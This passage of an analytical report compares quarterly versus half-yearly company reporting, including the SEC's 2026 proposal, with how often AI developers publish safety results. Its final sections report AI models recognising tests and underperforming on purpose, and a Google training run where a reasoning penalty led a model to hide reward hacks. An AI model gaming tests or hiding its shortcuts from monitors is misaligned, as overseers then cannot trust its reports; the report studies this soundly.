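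The same paper cites a 2005 survey in which Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked American executives what they would do to meet an earnings target. Eighty percent of the finance chiefs said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, if they were under pressure to meet a quarterly target. Almost 40% would give customers incentives to buy sooner, and a majority would delay a profitable investment. Managers have little reason to exaggerate how much value they would sacrifice. But all of them already reported quarterly, so the survey cannot show whether they would behave better with fewer reports. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), an American research group that wants to keep quarterly reporting, points out that the executives were worried about share prices, analysts' expectations and their own careers. Those pressures would remain under a six-monthly rule.

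### Evidence of gaming in Europe

Researchers can't usually see why a company offered a discount, so they look for unusual figures. They estimate what is normal for a company with given sales and subtract that from what the company actually did:

abnormal spending = actual spending − normal spending

Heavy discounting leaves a company with unusually little cash relative to its sales. Overproduction leads to unusually high production costs, and postponing research or advertising leads to unusually low discretionary spending. The 2011 paper combined these signs into a single score and compared European countries that required quarterly reports with those that required only half-yearly ones. Quarterly reporters scored higher, especially in years when they had narrowly avoided a loss or beaten the previous year's profit.

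Countries differ in many ways, so the published version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Ernstberger, Link and colleagues, 2017), instead looked at what happened when the EU introduced its interim statements. Signs of real earnings management increased among companies that had to switch, compared with similar companies in countries that already required quarterly reporting. The increase was larger where investors put more pressure on the share price and where the interim statements were less informative. In *Myopic managers* (2016), a summary on the website of his university, TUM, Ernstberger adds that operating performance rose briefly and then fell, as the example above would predict.

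Nallareddy and colleagues dispute these findings. They say the European study took its quarterly data from a database that fills in missing quarters, so it may have misclassified some companies. When they repeated the analysis for Britain with data they had collected by hand, the effect disappeared. They also doubt the study's measure of manipulation, because in one table the estimated manipulation was more than one and a half times the companies' earnings, which seems implausibly large.

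Finding no effect in Britain does not rule it out elsewhere. The 2011 paper found more real earnings management in countries with weak legal enforcement and less reliable accounts, and Britain is probably not one of them. But the problem with the database could affect every country in the study. The 2011 paper's estimate of how much gaming the rule caused is therefore uncertain until someone repeats the whole European analysis with hand-checked data. The method of gaming is much less uncertain, because so many managers say they would use it.

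### What investors do when reports are rare

While trading derivatives at JP Morgan in the early 2000s, Salman Arif noticed that shares in foreign companies often moved sharply when an American competitor announced its results. Vodafone's share price, for example, would move when Verizon reported. He explains in the Carlson School's *Why quarterly reporting benefits the economy* that he wondered whether the reaction was different when the foreign company had no results of its own to publish.

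Arif and De George (2015), in *Does financial reporting frequency affect how earnings news travels around the world*, collected 2,731 quarterly announcements by leading American companies between 2001 and 2012. They matched these with companies in the same industries in 31 other countries. Some of the foreign companies reported only half-yearly, so each year they had two quarters with results and two without. The researchers could therefore compare the same company with itself. In simplified form, they estimated

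foreign share's return = a + b × American share's return

over the three days around the American announcement. The number b shows how strongly investors in the foreign company respond to the American one's news. Suppose that a 10% fall in the American share goes with a 1% fall in the foreign share when the foreign company has results due for that quarter. In a quarter without results, the foreign share would fall by almost 2%, according to the published version, Arif and De George (2020), in *The Dark Side of Low Financial Reporting Frequency*. The earlier version had put the ratio at three to one.

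Investors who know less about a company should give more weight to news about its competitors, so a stronger reaction is not necessarily a mistake. But the price tended to move back when the foreign company published its own results, which is evidence that investors had overreacted. In the earlier version, someone who bought shares in the companies that reported half-yearly and had reacted worst to American news, and sold short those that had reacted best, would have gained 0.84% in the three days around the companies' next results. There was no significant reversal after quarters in which the companies reported.

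Bad news spread more than good news, particularly in quarters when companies didn't report results. Arif and De George also looked at European companies that moved from half-yearly to quarterly reporting around 2007. After the move, their shares became less sensitive to American news in the first and third quarters, which now had reports, but not in the second and fourth. This makes it less likely that half-yearly reporters' shares are more sensitive simply because they are a different kind of company, with more excitable investors.

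Other sources of news are therefore an imperfect substitute for a company's own report, since investors used them but often drew the wrong conclusion.

### Singapore's size threshold

From 2003, Singapore required companies with a market value above S$75 million to publish quarterly financial statements. A company had to publish within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and had to keep reporting quarterly even if its value later fell below the threshold, as the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2020) explains.

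A sharp threshold is useful for research. A company worth S$76 million is not very different from one worth S$74 million, except that the first has to report quarterly. If their outcomes differ by more than their sizes would explain, the rule is the likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, works best when companies can't easily choose their side of the threshold. That is hard to do here because a company's market value depends on its share price, which it does not set.

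In *The effect of mandatory quarterly reporting on firm value*, Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus (2019) used Singapore's S$75 million threshold and found that the requirement reduced a company's value by about 5%, or S$3.75 million for a company at the threshold. They found no evidence that quarterly reports gave investors better information about these companies or made managers invest short-sightedly. The companies probably lost value because investors expected the reports to cost a small company more than they were worth.

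The method cannot show how the rule affected large companies, because it only compares companies near the line. Large companies have more investors to use a report and more revenue to pay for it. Kajüter and colleagues also found signs that quarterly reports by large companies helped investors in small companies that did not report quarterly, which is a benefit of the effect Arif and De George observed. Because a large company pays the whole cost of its reports while some of the benefit goes to investors in its competitors, regulators have a reason to require more reports than the company would choose to publish.

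An article in the Business Times (2017), a Singapore newspaper, objected that the research described the market when the rule began, almost 15 years earlier. Many foreign companies, including a wave of Chinese ones, had listed in Singapore since then, so investors might need quarterly reports more than before. The article also cited a study of 9,900 quarterly reports from 2007 to 2015, in which two professors at the National University of Singapore found strong evidence that the reports were useful. Both studies could be right, because a report can be useful to investors and still cost a small company too much.

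### Quarterly reports only for risky companies

In January 2020 the regulatory arm of the Singapore Exchange replaced the size threshold with a risk-based test. Mak and Chew (2020) report that the regulator considered the new approach more targeted and less arbitrary. From 7 February, a company had to report quarterly only if its auditor had qualified its opinion of the accounts or doubted that the company could stay in business, or if the exchange had other concerns, such as serious failures to disclose information.

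About 100 companies met these conditions, according to The Edge Singapore. About 60% met them because of the auditor's opinion, 30% because of doubts about their survival, and 10% because of the exchange's own concerns. Other companies still had to publish half-yearly accounts and announce important developments promptly. The exchange also encouraged companies to publish updates in between, according to CNPLaw's *Changes to the quarterly reporting framework for SGX listed companies* (2020).

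This rule combines a fixed schedule with an event trigger, because a warning sign moves a company from two reports a year to four. The extra work falls where problems are most likely, but only after someone notices the warning sign. A company whose trouble begins between half-yearly reports may not meet any of the conditions until much of the damage is done. Companies on the quarterly schedule also had to state on the cover of each report that the exchange required it, which made a quarterly report, once a sign of openness, closer to a public warning.

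Wang and Jongjaroenkamol of Singapore Management University (SMU) assessed the change in their *Study on the risk-based quarterly reporting regime* (2024). They concluded that it had not hurt the market and had let companies decide how to use the time they saved and what to disclose voluntarily, according to SMU's *Companies choices pivotal under current quarterly reporting regime* (2024). The regulator that made the change supported the study, so its conclusions call for some caution. The companies still reporting quarterly are also the troubled ones, so any study that simply compared them with other companies would make quarterly reporting look harmful even if it helped.

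### Why the results differ from the American ones

The studies measured different rules in different ways.

| Study | New requirement | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft and colleagues, America | Six-monthly or quarterly accounts, 1950–1970 | Similar companies already reporting quarterly | Investment fell |
| Nallareddy and colleagues, Britain | Quarterly statements, mostly text, from 2007 | Companies already reporting quarterly by choice | No detectable effect on investment |
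| Ernstberger and colleagues, EU | Interim management statements, from 2007 | Similar companies in countries with an earlier quarterly requirement | More signs of real earnings management |
| Kajüter and colleagues, Singapore | Quarterly financial statements, from 2003 | Companies just below the size threshold | Lower value, no evidence of short-sighted investment |

The most obvious explanation for the British result is that most companies' reports gave no quarterly profit, so investors could not misread a weak early figure the way they do in the model by Gigler and colleagues. Companies' own forecasts were also nearly always for the whole year, which left managers with no quarterly target to hit. Since many companies had already been issuing trading statements, the new rule may also have changed less than one would expect from its wording.

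Differences in content don't explain all the findings, though. Singapore required proper financial statements, and Kajüter and colleagues still found no short-sighted investment, at least among small companies. The European study also found more gaming where the statements said less. Perhaps investors who get a vague statement rely more on the few figures available, such as half-yearly profit, which gives managers more reason to manipulate them. If so, a report with little detail may spare long-term projects from a misleading quarterly number but make gaming easier to hide, though nobody has tested this directly.

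The difference in time period probably does not explain the British result. Nallareddy and colleagues list several changes since the 1970s, including shorter careers for chief executives, more activist hedge funds and investors who hold shares for less than a year on average. Most of these changes should have made the effect larger in Britain than in America, although better information between reports could have made it smaller.

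Voluntary reporters in Britain were also an unstable control group, because their own reports became thinner after 2007. If fuller quarterly reports discourage investment, thinner ones should have led this group to invest more, making the switchers look worse by comparison. The study found no such gap, which makes the British result a little stronger. Ernstberger and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out voluntary reporters and using controls from other countries, but the many other differences between those countries in 2008 could have affected their result.

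Researchers also disagree about how more frequent reporting affects company performance. Ernstberger and colleagues found that performance fell after a brief rise. Hillegeist and colleagues (2026) studied American and EU rule changes and found that more frequent reporting raised profitability for up to five years, which they think is because better-informed share prices help managers choose better investments. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites the Hillegeist result in its letter to the SEC. It also says that Ernstberger's European study found no harm to long-term value, which is hard to reconcile with that study's own summary.

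The evidence on ending quarterly reports is just as divided. In Britain and Singapore, the change seems to have done little damage beyond the loss of some analysts. But the committee's letter describes studies from Frankfurt, Vienna and Tel Aviv with worse results. In Vienna, shares became harder to trade and information asymmetry increased. In Tel Aviv, share prices fell when companies switched to half-yearly reports. In Frankfurt, Behrmann and colleagues (2025) found that less quarterly disclosure increased information asymmetry and reduced companies' value, most of all for large companies with many shareholders.

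The Frankfurt and Singapore results would be consistent if quarterly reports were worth their cost for large companies but not for small ones. That would support a threshold based on size, like the one Singapore abandoned. But an earlier study of Frankfurt by Knappstein, Muschallik and Schmidt (2020) found significant harm to smaller companies when disclosure was reduced, so researchers have not settled which companies need the extra reports, even on the same exchange.

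## The 2026 American proposal to let companies choose how often to report

Under Singapore's rules, a company's size, and later its risks, determined whether it had to report quarterly. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed leaving that decision to the companies. The law firm Orrick's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026) describes the proposal as part of a broader effort by SEC chairman Paul Atkins to make being a public company less burdensome.

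### One interim report in place of three

Under the proposal, an American public company could replace the three quarterly reports it files each year on Form 10-Q with one semiannual report on Form 10-S. It would still file an annual report. Form 10-S would require the same information and the same review by an accountant as Form 10-Q. The deadline would stay at 40 days after the end of the period for larger companies and 45 days for the rest.

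Investors in a large company whose year ends in December now get its January to March results by about 10 May. If the company switched to half-yearly reporting, they would get those results by about 9 August, combined with the results for April to June. The July to September results, now due in early November, would not appear until the annual report the following year.

A company would choose six-monthly reports by ticking a box on the cover of its annual report. The choice would hold for one financial year, so the company would have to tick the box again every year. If it left the box blank, it would have to report quarterly.

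Companies would still have to report major events on Form 8-K within four business days. In 1970 they had until ten days after the end of the month, and the list of events was much shorter. The SEC argues that investors would therefore still hear important news promptly. That is true of events on the list, such as a debt default, but a gradual fall in sales may not trigger a Form 8-K, and American law does not generally require companies to announce earnings between reports.

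### Why leave it to the companies?

The SEC says it is "unclear what frequency of periodic reporting would strike the best balance" between cheaper reporting for companies and earlier information for investors, and adds that the answer may vary by company. Investors in a young biotechnology company with no revenue, for example, may care about clinical trials and learn little from quarterly accounts. A company knows its own reporting costs, and investors will probably pay less for its shares if it reports less often than they want, so it has some reason to choose well.

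The SEC also accepts that companies are likely to publish less than would be best for the market as a whole, and it gives two reasons. Managers may want to delay bad news even when shareholders would be better off knowing it. A company also has little reason to consider how useful its reports are to competitors, analysts and investors in other companies.

The SEC hopes that lower reporting costs will encourage more companies to go public. The effect may be small. One study the SEC cites estimates that regulatory costs explain about 7% of the decline after 2000 in companies' likelihood of going public, and quarterly reports are only part of those costs.

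### Quarterly, six-monthly and hybrid reporters

The SEC expects some companies to keep filing Form 10-Q because their lenders, regulators or investors want it. Others would file Form 10-S and publish nothing regular in between. A third group, which the SEC calls hybrid reporters, would file Form 10-S but voluntarily continue to publish some quarterly figures, usually in an earnings release, the results announcement that most companies already make each quarter.

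| Type of reporter | January to March results | Results including April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | Form 10-Q, by about 10 May | Form 10-Q, by about 9 August |
| Hybrid | Earnings release, with contents the company chooses | Form 10-S, by about 9 August |
| Six-monthly | Nothing separate | Form 10-S, by about 9 August |

Many of the largest companies might file reports every six months but still release earnings every quarter. *The New SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal* (2026), a blog post from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, describes a survey of a committee of accounting chiefs from about 50 large companies. Of those who answered, 58% said they would most likely choose six-monthly reports, and all of them said they would keep their quarterly earnings releases. The drug company Eli Lilly has said it expects to do the same.

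An earnings release has to meet fewer requirements than a Form 10-Q. No accountant has to review it, it doesn't need full financial statements, and the company doesn't have to tag the figures so that software can read them. Some commenters add that companies face less legal liability for a release. The difference in liability is smaller than this suggests, because one of the rules they mention doesn't apply to the financial statements in Form 10-Q either, and the laws against fraud cover both documents.

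Investors also trust an earnings release partly because a reviewed report soon confirms it. For a hybrid reporter, that check would come later and be less precise. Suppose a company announces a first-quarter profit of $50 million and then reports $90 million for the half-year on Form 10-S. Investors will conclude that it made $40 million in the second quarter. But the total would be the same if it had made $40 million in the first quarter and $50 million in the second. The reviewed report can reveal a wrong total, but it may not reveal profit assigned to the wrong quarter. The SEC cites a study of companies that kept reporting voluntarily when they no longer had to. Their shares became harder to trade, which suggests that investors valued the voluntary figures less.

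### What the cost estimates count

The SEC estimated the cost of each form from the hours a company spends on it, at $616 an hour, plus fees for outside help:

Form 10-Q: 135 × $616 + $27,027 ≈ $110,000

Form 10-S: 162 × $616 + $32,432 ≈ $132,000

The SEC assumed that Form 10-S would take a fifth more work than Form 10-Q because it covers a longer period. A company that switched would file one Form 10-S a year instead of three Forms 10-Q, saving $198,000. The SEC also assumed that 20% of the 5,976 affected companies, or 1,195, would switch.

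| SEC estimate | Per year |
|---|---|
| Benefit: Forms 10-Q that companies no longer file | $394 million |
| Cost: Forms 10-S that they file instead | $158 million |
| Cost: completing the new box on various forms | $1 million |
| Net saving | $236 million |

The $394 million in benefits and $159 million in costs both measure paperwork, so comparing them does not show whether the rule's advantages outweigh its harms. The SEC discusses possible harms to investors at length, including shares that are harder to trade and a higher cost of capital, but does not quantify any of them.

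*Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (Alquist and Lewis, 2026) estimated one of these harms. Alquist works for the Managed Funds Association, a trade group for hedge funds and similar investors, and Lewis, of Vanderbilt University, wrote as its paid consultant. They considered what would happen if shareholders demanded a return just 0.05 percentage points higher from companies that switched.

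A $10 share on which shareholders had demanded a 10% return would lose only about five cents. Alquist and Lewis put the total loss across a fifth of the American stock market at between $94.2 billion and $176.9 billion, depending on how they estimated the return that shareholders demand now. Ten years of the SEC's net savings are worth about $2 billion today. On the lower estimate of the loss, a rise in the required return of about a thousandth of a percentage point would cancel out those savings.

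That makes a strong case that the SEC left out the cost that matters most, but it is much weaker evidence of that cost's size. Alquist and Lewis chose the 0.05 points as an illustration and did not derive it from research on reporting frequency. They also assumed that companies making up a fifth of the market by value would switch. If mostly small companies switched, the loss would be far smaller. It would also be smaller if most companies that switched became hybrid reporters, since investors would still get some quarterly figures.

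Both calculations depend on the 20% assumption. The SEC started from a 2019 survey by the Nasdaq exchange, in which 75% of 183 companies said they or their investors would benefit from six-monthly reports. It then lowered the figure to 20% to allow for pressure from investors and lenders. Alquist and Lewis think 20% is still too high, because fewer than 10% of British companies stopped reporting quarterly when they were free to. At the British rate, the savings would fall by more than half.

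The British figure is probably not the right comparison, however, because the SEC reads that research as counting only companies that stopped publishing quarterly results altogether. The SEC's own estimate would also count hybrid reporters as having switched. If the large companies' accounting chiefs do what they say, well over 20% of companies like theirs could switch, most of them to hybrid reporting.

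### Objections and replies

Investors have mostly reacted badly. The CFA Institute surveyed more than 2,500 of its members and found that about 70% opposed letting companies decide or change how often they report. Nearly 85% were worried about comparability. These members use company reports in their work and do not pay to produce them, so their opposition is unsurprising, but they are also well placed to judge what they would lose. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports similar warnings from financial advisers' organizations, which expect wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients.

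*62% of investors oppose SEC proposal to reduce public company quarterly reports* (Sagalow, 2026) describes another, less useful survey. Respondents seem to have been asked whether the SEC should require companies to report less often, which the proposal would not do.

By 18 July, Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, had counted more than 108,000 comment letters to the SEC, of which 255 supported the proposal. By 8 August the total had passed 170,000, with 99.5% opposed, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The count reflects who felt strongly enough to write more than it reflects general opinion. The SEC also isn't holding a vote, and the CFA Institute notes that a letter from a large company or an industry association can carry more weight than scores of others.

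Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reports that a group of professors at the University of Pennsylvania's business school conclude that the SEC overstates the benefits of six-monthly reports and understates the harms. One of them, Richard Lambert, co-wrote a 2007 paper that the SEC cites as evidence that better disclosure lowers a company's cost of capital.

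The SEC under Atkins has defended the proposal as balanced, arguing that it lowers costs while keeping the main protections for investors, since no company has to report less often and Form 8-K remains in place. Companies that support the proposal argue that Form 10-Q largely repeats their earnings releases. ExxonMobil has suggested, as a compromise, letting companies file their first- and third-quarter financial statements on Form 8-K without preparing the rest of a Form 10-Q.

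The academic case for the proposal rests mainly on short-termism, especially the drop in investment that Kraft and colleagues found. The SEC also cites research in which companies followed by more analysts produced fewer patents, so losing some analysts might not be entirely bad for a company. But the SEC calls the evidence on investment mixed, and says that executives' pay and companies' own earnings forecasts may matter more than the reporting schedule.

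Hybrid reporting weakens the argument further. Alquist and Lewis point out that the pressure to hit a quarterly target comes from earnings announcements and analysts' forecasts, and hybrid reporters would keep both. Such a company would save money on paperwork, but investors could still misread a weak early profit. To reduce short-termism, it would have to stop publishing quarterly profits altogether, which would also deprive investors of the most information.

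Alquist and Lewis would prefer the SEC to shorten the quarterly report, because removing duplicated or unimportant material would save money without making investors wait longer. The SEC replied that a shorter form would apply to every company, whereas a choice of schedule would let each company pick one that suits its circumstances.

### Why the choice lasts a year

The SEC says it would fix the choice for a year because investors might otherwise be confused about when to expect a company's next report. Fixing the choice also makes it harder for a company to hide a bad quarter by switching to six-month reports. Suppose a company that normally earns $100 million a quarter earns $60 million in the first quarter and $130 million in the second. If it reports quarterly, investors see a profit 40% below normal in May. If it reports every six months, they see $190 million in August, which is only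 5% below normal. If the second quarter had been just as bad as the first, reporting every six months would still have delayed the bad news by three months.

Under the proposal, a company must choose how often to report when it files its annual report, typically in February or March, before the first quarter has ended. The decision also covers the third quarter, about which its managers know very little at that point. A company that could instead decide one report at a time would have an incentive to file after a good quarter and skip the report after a bad one.

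But managers will already have seen January's results, and perhaps February's. Alquist and Lewis argue that the right to switch is therefore worth most to companies that expect bad news. The SEC would also let a company correct a box it had ticked or left blank by mistake, up to the date when its first quarterly report would be due. By then managers know how the whole quarter went, so a dishonest company could change its choice by falsely claiming a mistake.

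A bigger weakness is that the rule covers only the reports a company has to file. A company that files every six months could still voluntarily announce the results of a good quarter and say nothing about a bad one. Alquist and Lewis suggest requiring any company that publishes voluntary quarterly figures to keep doing so for a minimum period. This would prevent much of the selective reporting, although some companies might respond by publishing no voluntary figures.

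Investors may also sell shares in companies that choose to report less often. According to research the SEC cites, companies that stopped publishing quarterly earnings forecasts had been performing worse than those that continued, and their share prices fell when they announced the change. A similar reaction to six-monthly reporting would discourage companies from using it to hide bad news, but it would also hurt companies that only wanted to save money, because investors cannot easily tell which motive a company has.

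### Comparing companies on different schedules

Investors can add two quarterly figures to get a half-yearly total, but they can't work out the quarterly figures from the total alone. Suppose one retailer reports sales of $40 million and $60 million for two quarters, and a competitor reports $100 million for the half-year. The competitor's sales may have grown in the same way, or they may have fallen from $70 million to $30 million. Investors can compare the two companies only over the half-year, so the competitor's choice to report less often makes the first retailer's quarterly reports less useful too.

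The effect grows quickly as more companies switch. If a share s of companies chooses six-monthly reports, and they are spread evenly across industries, the chance that two companies picked at random both file quarterly is

(1 − s)²

If 20% of companies switched to semiannual reporting, as the SEC assumes, the chance that two companies picked at random both still report quarterly would be 64%. At the 58% in the survey of accounting chiefs, it would be about 18%. Earnings releases from hybrid reporters would fill some of the gap, but companies choose what goes into them. *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* (Persson, 2026) raises a similar concern, that a system with more options may leave the market less standardised.

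Even two companies that both report every six months may cover different periods. If one company's year ends in December and another's ends in March, their first half-years run from January to June and from April to September, so only three months overlap. The SEC considers this a limited problem because about 85% of companies end their year in December or June, and their half-years line up. Matching half-years do not help investors compare a quarterly reporter with a six-monthly one in the same industry, and this is the loss of comparability that Alquist and Lewis emphasise.

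The proposal does more to protect comparisons of one company over time. A company that returned to quarterly reports would have to show each quarter next to the same quarter of the previous year, even if it had never published that earlier quarter separately. It might have to prepare the earlier figures and have an accountant review them, so that investors would not have to estimate them.

### Where the rule stands in December 2026

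The public comment period closed on 6 July, but by early December the SEC had not adopted the rule or set a date for it to take effect. If the SEC adopts it before the end of the year, companies whose financial year ends in December could first choose six-monthly reporting in the annual reports they file in early 2027, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026). The first quarterly reports they could skip would then be those due in May 2027.

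## What carries over from company accounts to model tests

No study has yet measured what happens when AI companies report safety results more or less often, and such a study would be hard to do. Kraft and colleagues could compare hundreds of companies, but only a handful of developers build the most capable models, and each uses its own tests. For now, anyone deciding how often developers should report has to argue by analogy from company accounts, and some of the financial findings apply to AI much better than others.

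### Profit over a quarter and a test on one day

A quarter's profit depends on about 90 days of sales and costs, so a manager can raise it by bringing April's sales into March. A safety test measures one version of a model at the time of the test, so a developer cannot improve a report by moving a good result into it from the next one. Incident counts are an exception, because a company that reports how often a model got round its safeguards during a quarter can lower the count by waiting until April to classify something that happened in March.

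A manager who reports some of next quarter's profit early leaves less to report next quarter, and researchers can look for that drop. A developer that times a test for when its model is performing well causes no such drop in the next period, so this kind of gaming has less downside for the developer and is harder to detect.

The balance sheet is a closer match than the profit figure, because it lists what a company owns and owes on a single date. A company can repay a loan on 30 December and borrow the money again on 2 January. A developer could do something similar with a filter. Suppose that 2% of attacks succeed when the filter is strict and 10% when it is loose, and that the developer makes it strict for only ten days around the coverage date. A quarterly report would give 2%, but the average over the 91 days is

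(10 × 2% + 81 × 10%) / 91 ≈ 9.1%

With monthly reports, the developer would have to keep the filter strict for 30 days a quarter, and the average would fall to about 7.4%. More frequent reports make the trick harder but don't prevent it. It would be better for an outsider to pick the test date at random and keep it secret, since the chance of landing on one of the ten strict days under quarterly reporting is only 11%.

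### Ways to game a safety report

| Method | What the developer does | What would help to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Makes a risky change just after the coverage date | A dated log of all changes |
| Choosing the version | Tests several versions or settings and reports the best | Results for every version tested, and a statement of which one is in use |
| Training towards the test | Trains the model on tasks like those in the test | New tasks that the developer has not seen |
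| Weak testing | Makes little effort to bring out a dangerous ability | The time, attempts and computing spent on each test |
| Changing the test | Replaces a test that has started to give bad results | Old and new versions run on both tests |
| Delay or omission | Publishes late, or leaves out an awkward result | A deadline and a fixed list of contents |

A developer that chooses which version's results to report can appear to have made its model safer even when all the versions are equally safe. Suppose that attacks succeed 10% of the time against each of five versions, and the developer tries 100 attacks on each. Each measured success rate then has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the five will average about 6.5%, so a developer that reports only that one will seem to have cut successful attacks by about a third.

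Training towards a test can happen by accident, for example when test questions end up in the text a model learns from. Anthropic discussed this problem in its 2025 pilot risk report, where it also wrote that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation (its efforts to bring out everything a model can do) when it tested for the ability to sabotage work. Poor elicitation is a particular problem in tests for dangerous abilities because a low score is reassuring. A company that counts its sales carelessly will usually report too little profit and look worse, whereas a developer that tests carelessly for bioweapons knowledge will look safer.

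Delay is the simplest method, though not every delay is deliberate. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

A safety evaluation can also mislead when everyone at the company is honest, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem, including deliberate underperformance, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Accountants don't have this problem when they check the stock in a warehouse, because counting the stock doesn't change it.

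### How a penalty taught a model to hide its shortcuts

Google has measured what can happen when training penalises a visible sign of bad behaviour. Developers reward models for completing tasks, but a model sometimes earns the reward without doing the work, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. This is called reward hacking, and one way to catch it is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this written reasoning.

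Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's safety report.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, from 100 to 126, most of the 61% fall in open discussion of shortcuts came from a change in wording. The model would still have mentioned about 80 shortcuts, down from 89, while the number it took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to about 46. Someone who saw only the 61% fall would instead have concluded that the model had become much more honest.

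In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that gave out rewards, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions in the other run, although there were only two runs to compare. The run with the penalty was also small and not part of any production model.

Google's training run shows that when a developer trains a model against a measure, the measure can improve while the behaviour gets worse. Google could detect this because it also examined the model's solutions. A safety report is therefore easier to trust when it includes a measure that the developer does not use in training. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The run cannot show that reporting causes concealment, or that monthly reports cause more of it than yearly ones,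 because the pressure came from a training penalty, not a report. A published figure puts pressure on people, who may or may not respond by training the model to improve it.

### Who would react to a bad result?

In the model by Gigler and colleagues, a manager turns down a good project because investors will misread its weak early profit. For an AI company, careful testing could produce the misleading figure. Suppose two developers each have a model with ten serious flaws. One tests for a day and finds two, while the other tests for a month, finds eight and starts to fix them. In their next reports, the careful developer's model appears to have four times as many serious flaws.

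If readers could see how hard each developer had looked, they would probably draw the opposite conclusion. The problem in the investment model also disappears when the project is visible. This is a strong reason to publish how much effort went into each test along with the result, however often developers report.

The mechanism also works only if the company fears how some audience will react, and AI companies have several such audiences. Business customers may switch to a competitor if attackers can easily take over a model that reads their email. These customers also dislike models that refuse innocent requests, so they can push a company towards weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones. Regulators can demand changes after a bad result, which gives a company some reason to avoid tests that might produce one.

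Rivals put pressure on a company because they gain ground whenever it stops to investigate a problem. The State of AI, a commentary site, reports that a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. This pressure would exist without safety reports, and reports might reduce it if they showed each company that the others were also taking time to test.

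The work most at risk is work that will not improve the next report, such as studying how models work internally or developing tests to replace ones that have become too easy. Cheng points out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which publishes some of the company's highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. A company can more easily postpone work if it has not published a goal that outsiders can hold it to.

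Frequent reporting could displace this work even if nobody feared a bad reaction. A large company can pay for a Form 10-Q without touching its research budget, but skilled safety researchers are harder to hire. Suppose a team has 100 person-weeks each quarter and a full set of safety evaluations takes 20. Quarterly reports would leave 80 person-weeks for other work, and monthly reports would leave 40. Automating the tests would save some of this time, though someone would still have to interpret unexpected results.

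### Anthropic's reports to investors

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so it now has to report to investors as well as publishing system cards. It had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and filed the public version on 26 October. At its 2026 pace, the company will launch three or four models each financial quarter.

Shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI. The founders' company holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Investors could not vote the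 managers out over a bad safety result or a costly delay to fix one.

Shareholders could still sell their shares, which matters if the company needs to raise money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand. He adds that the company is profitable and may not need new shareholders soon. He also thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic was already adjusting what it wrote about safety to suit investors before it had any public shareholders.

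In its S-1 filing, Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is like a retailer telling investors that it might lose the ability to count its sales. Anthropic also warns that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect the problem.

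The State of AI notes that Anthropic could once discuss extreme risks with few consequences, but is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. Liability discourages false reassurance, but it also encourages companies to list every risk their lawyers can identify. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mowshowitz found that much of the filing was repetitive. A warning that something could happen is also less useful for tracking changes than a measured rate, which readers can compare from one system card to the next.

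Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them. The filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares, so it treats harm to outsiders mainly as a cost to the company. System cards already do part of what Chakravorti wants, and would do more if they had to follow common rules, as a prospectus does.

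The filing also shows that a coverage date nearly four months old can leave out a great deal, even when nobody is trying to conceal it. It reported first-half revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, so the quarter missing from the filing brought in more than the half-year it covered. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding the third-quarter figures. Mowshowitz thinks the company could not prepare them to the required standard in the 26 days after the quarter ended, and he expected them in the next amendment. Anthropic had also launched five models between the end of June and the filing.

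### Without common standards or an auditor

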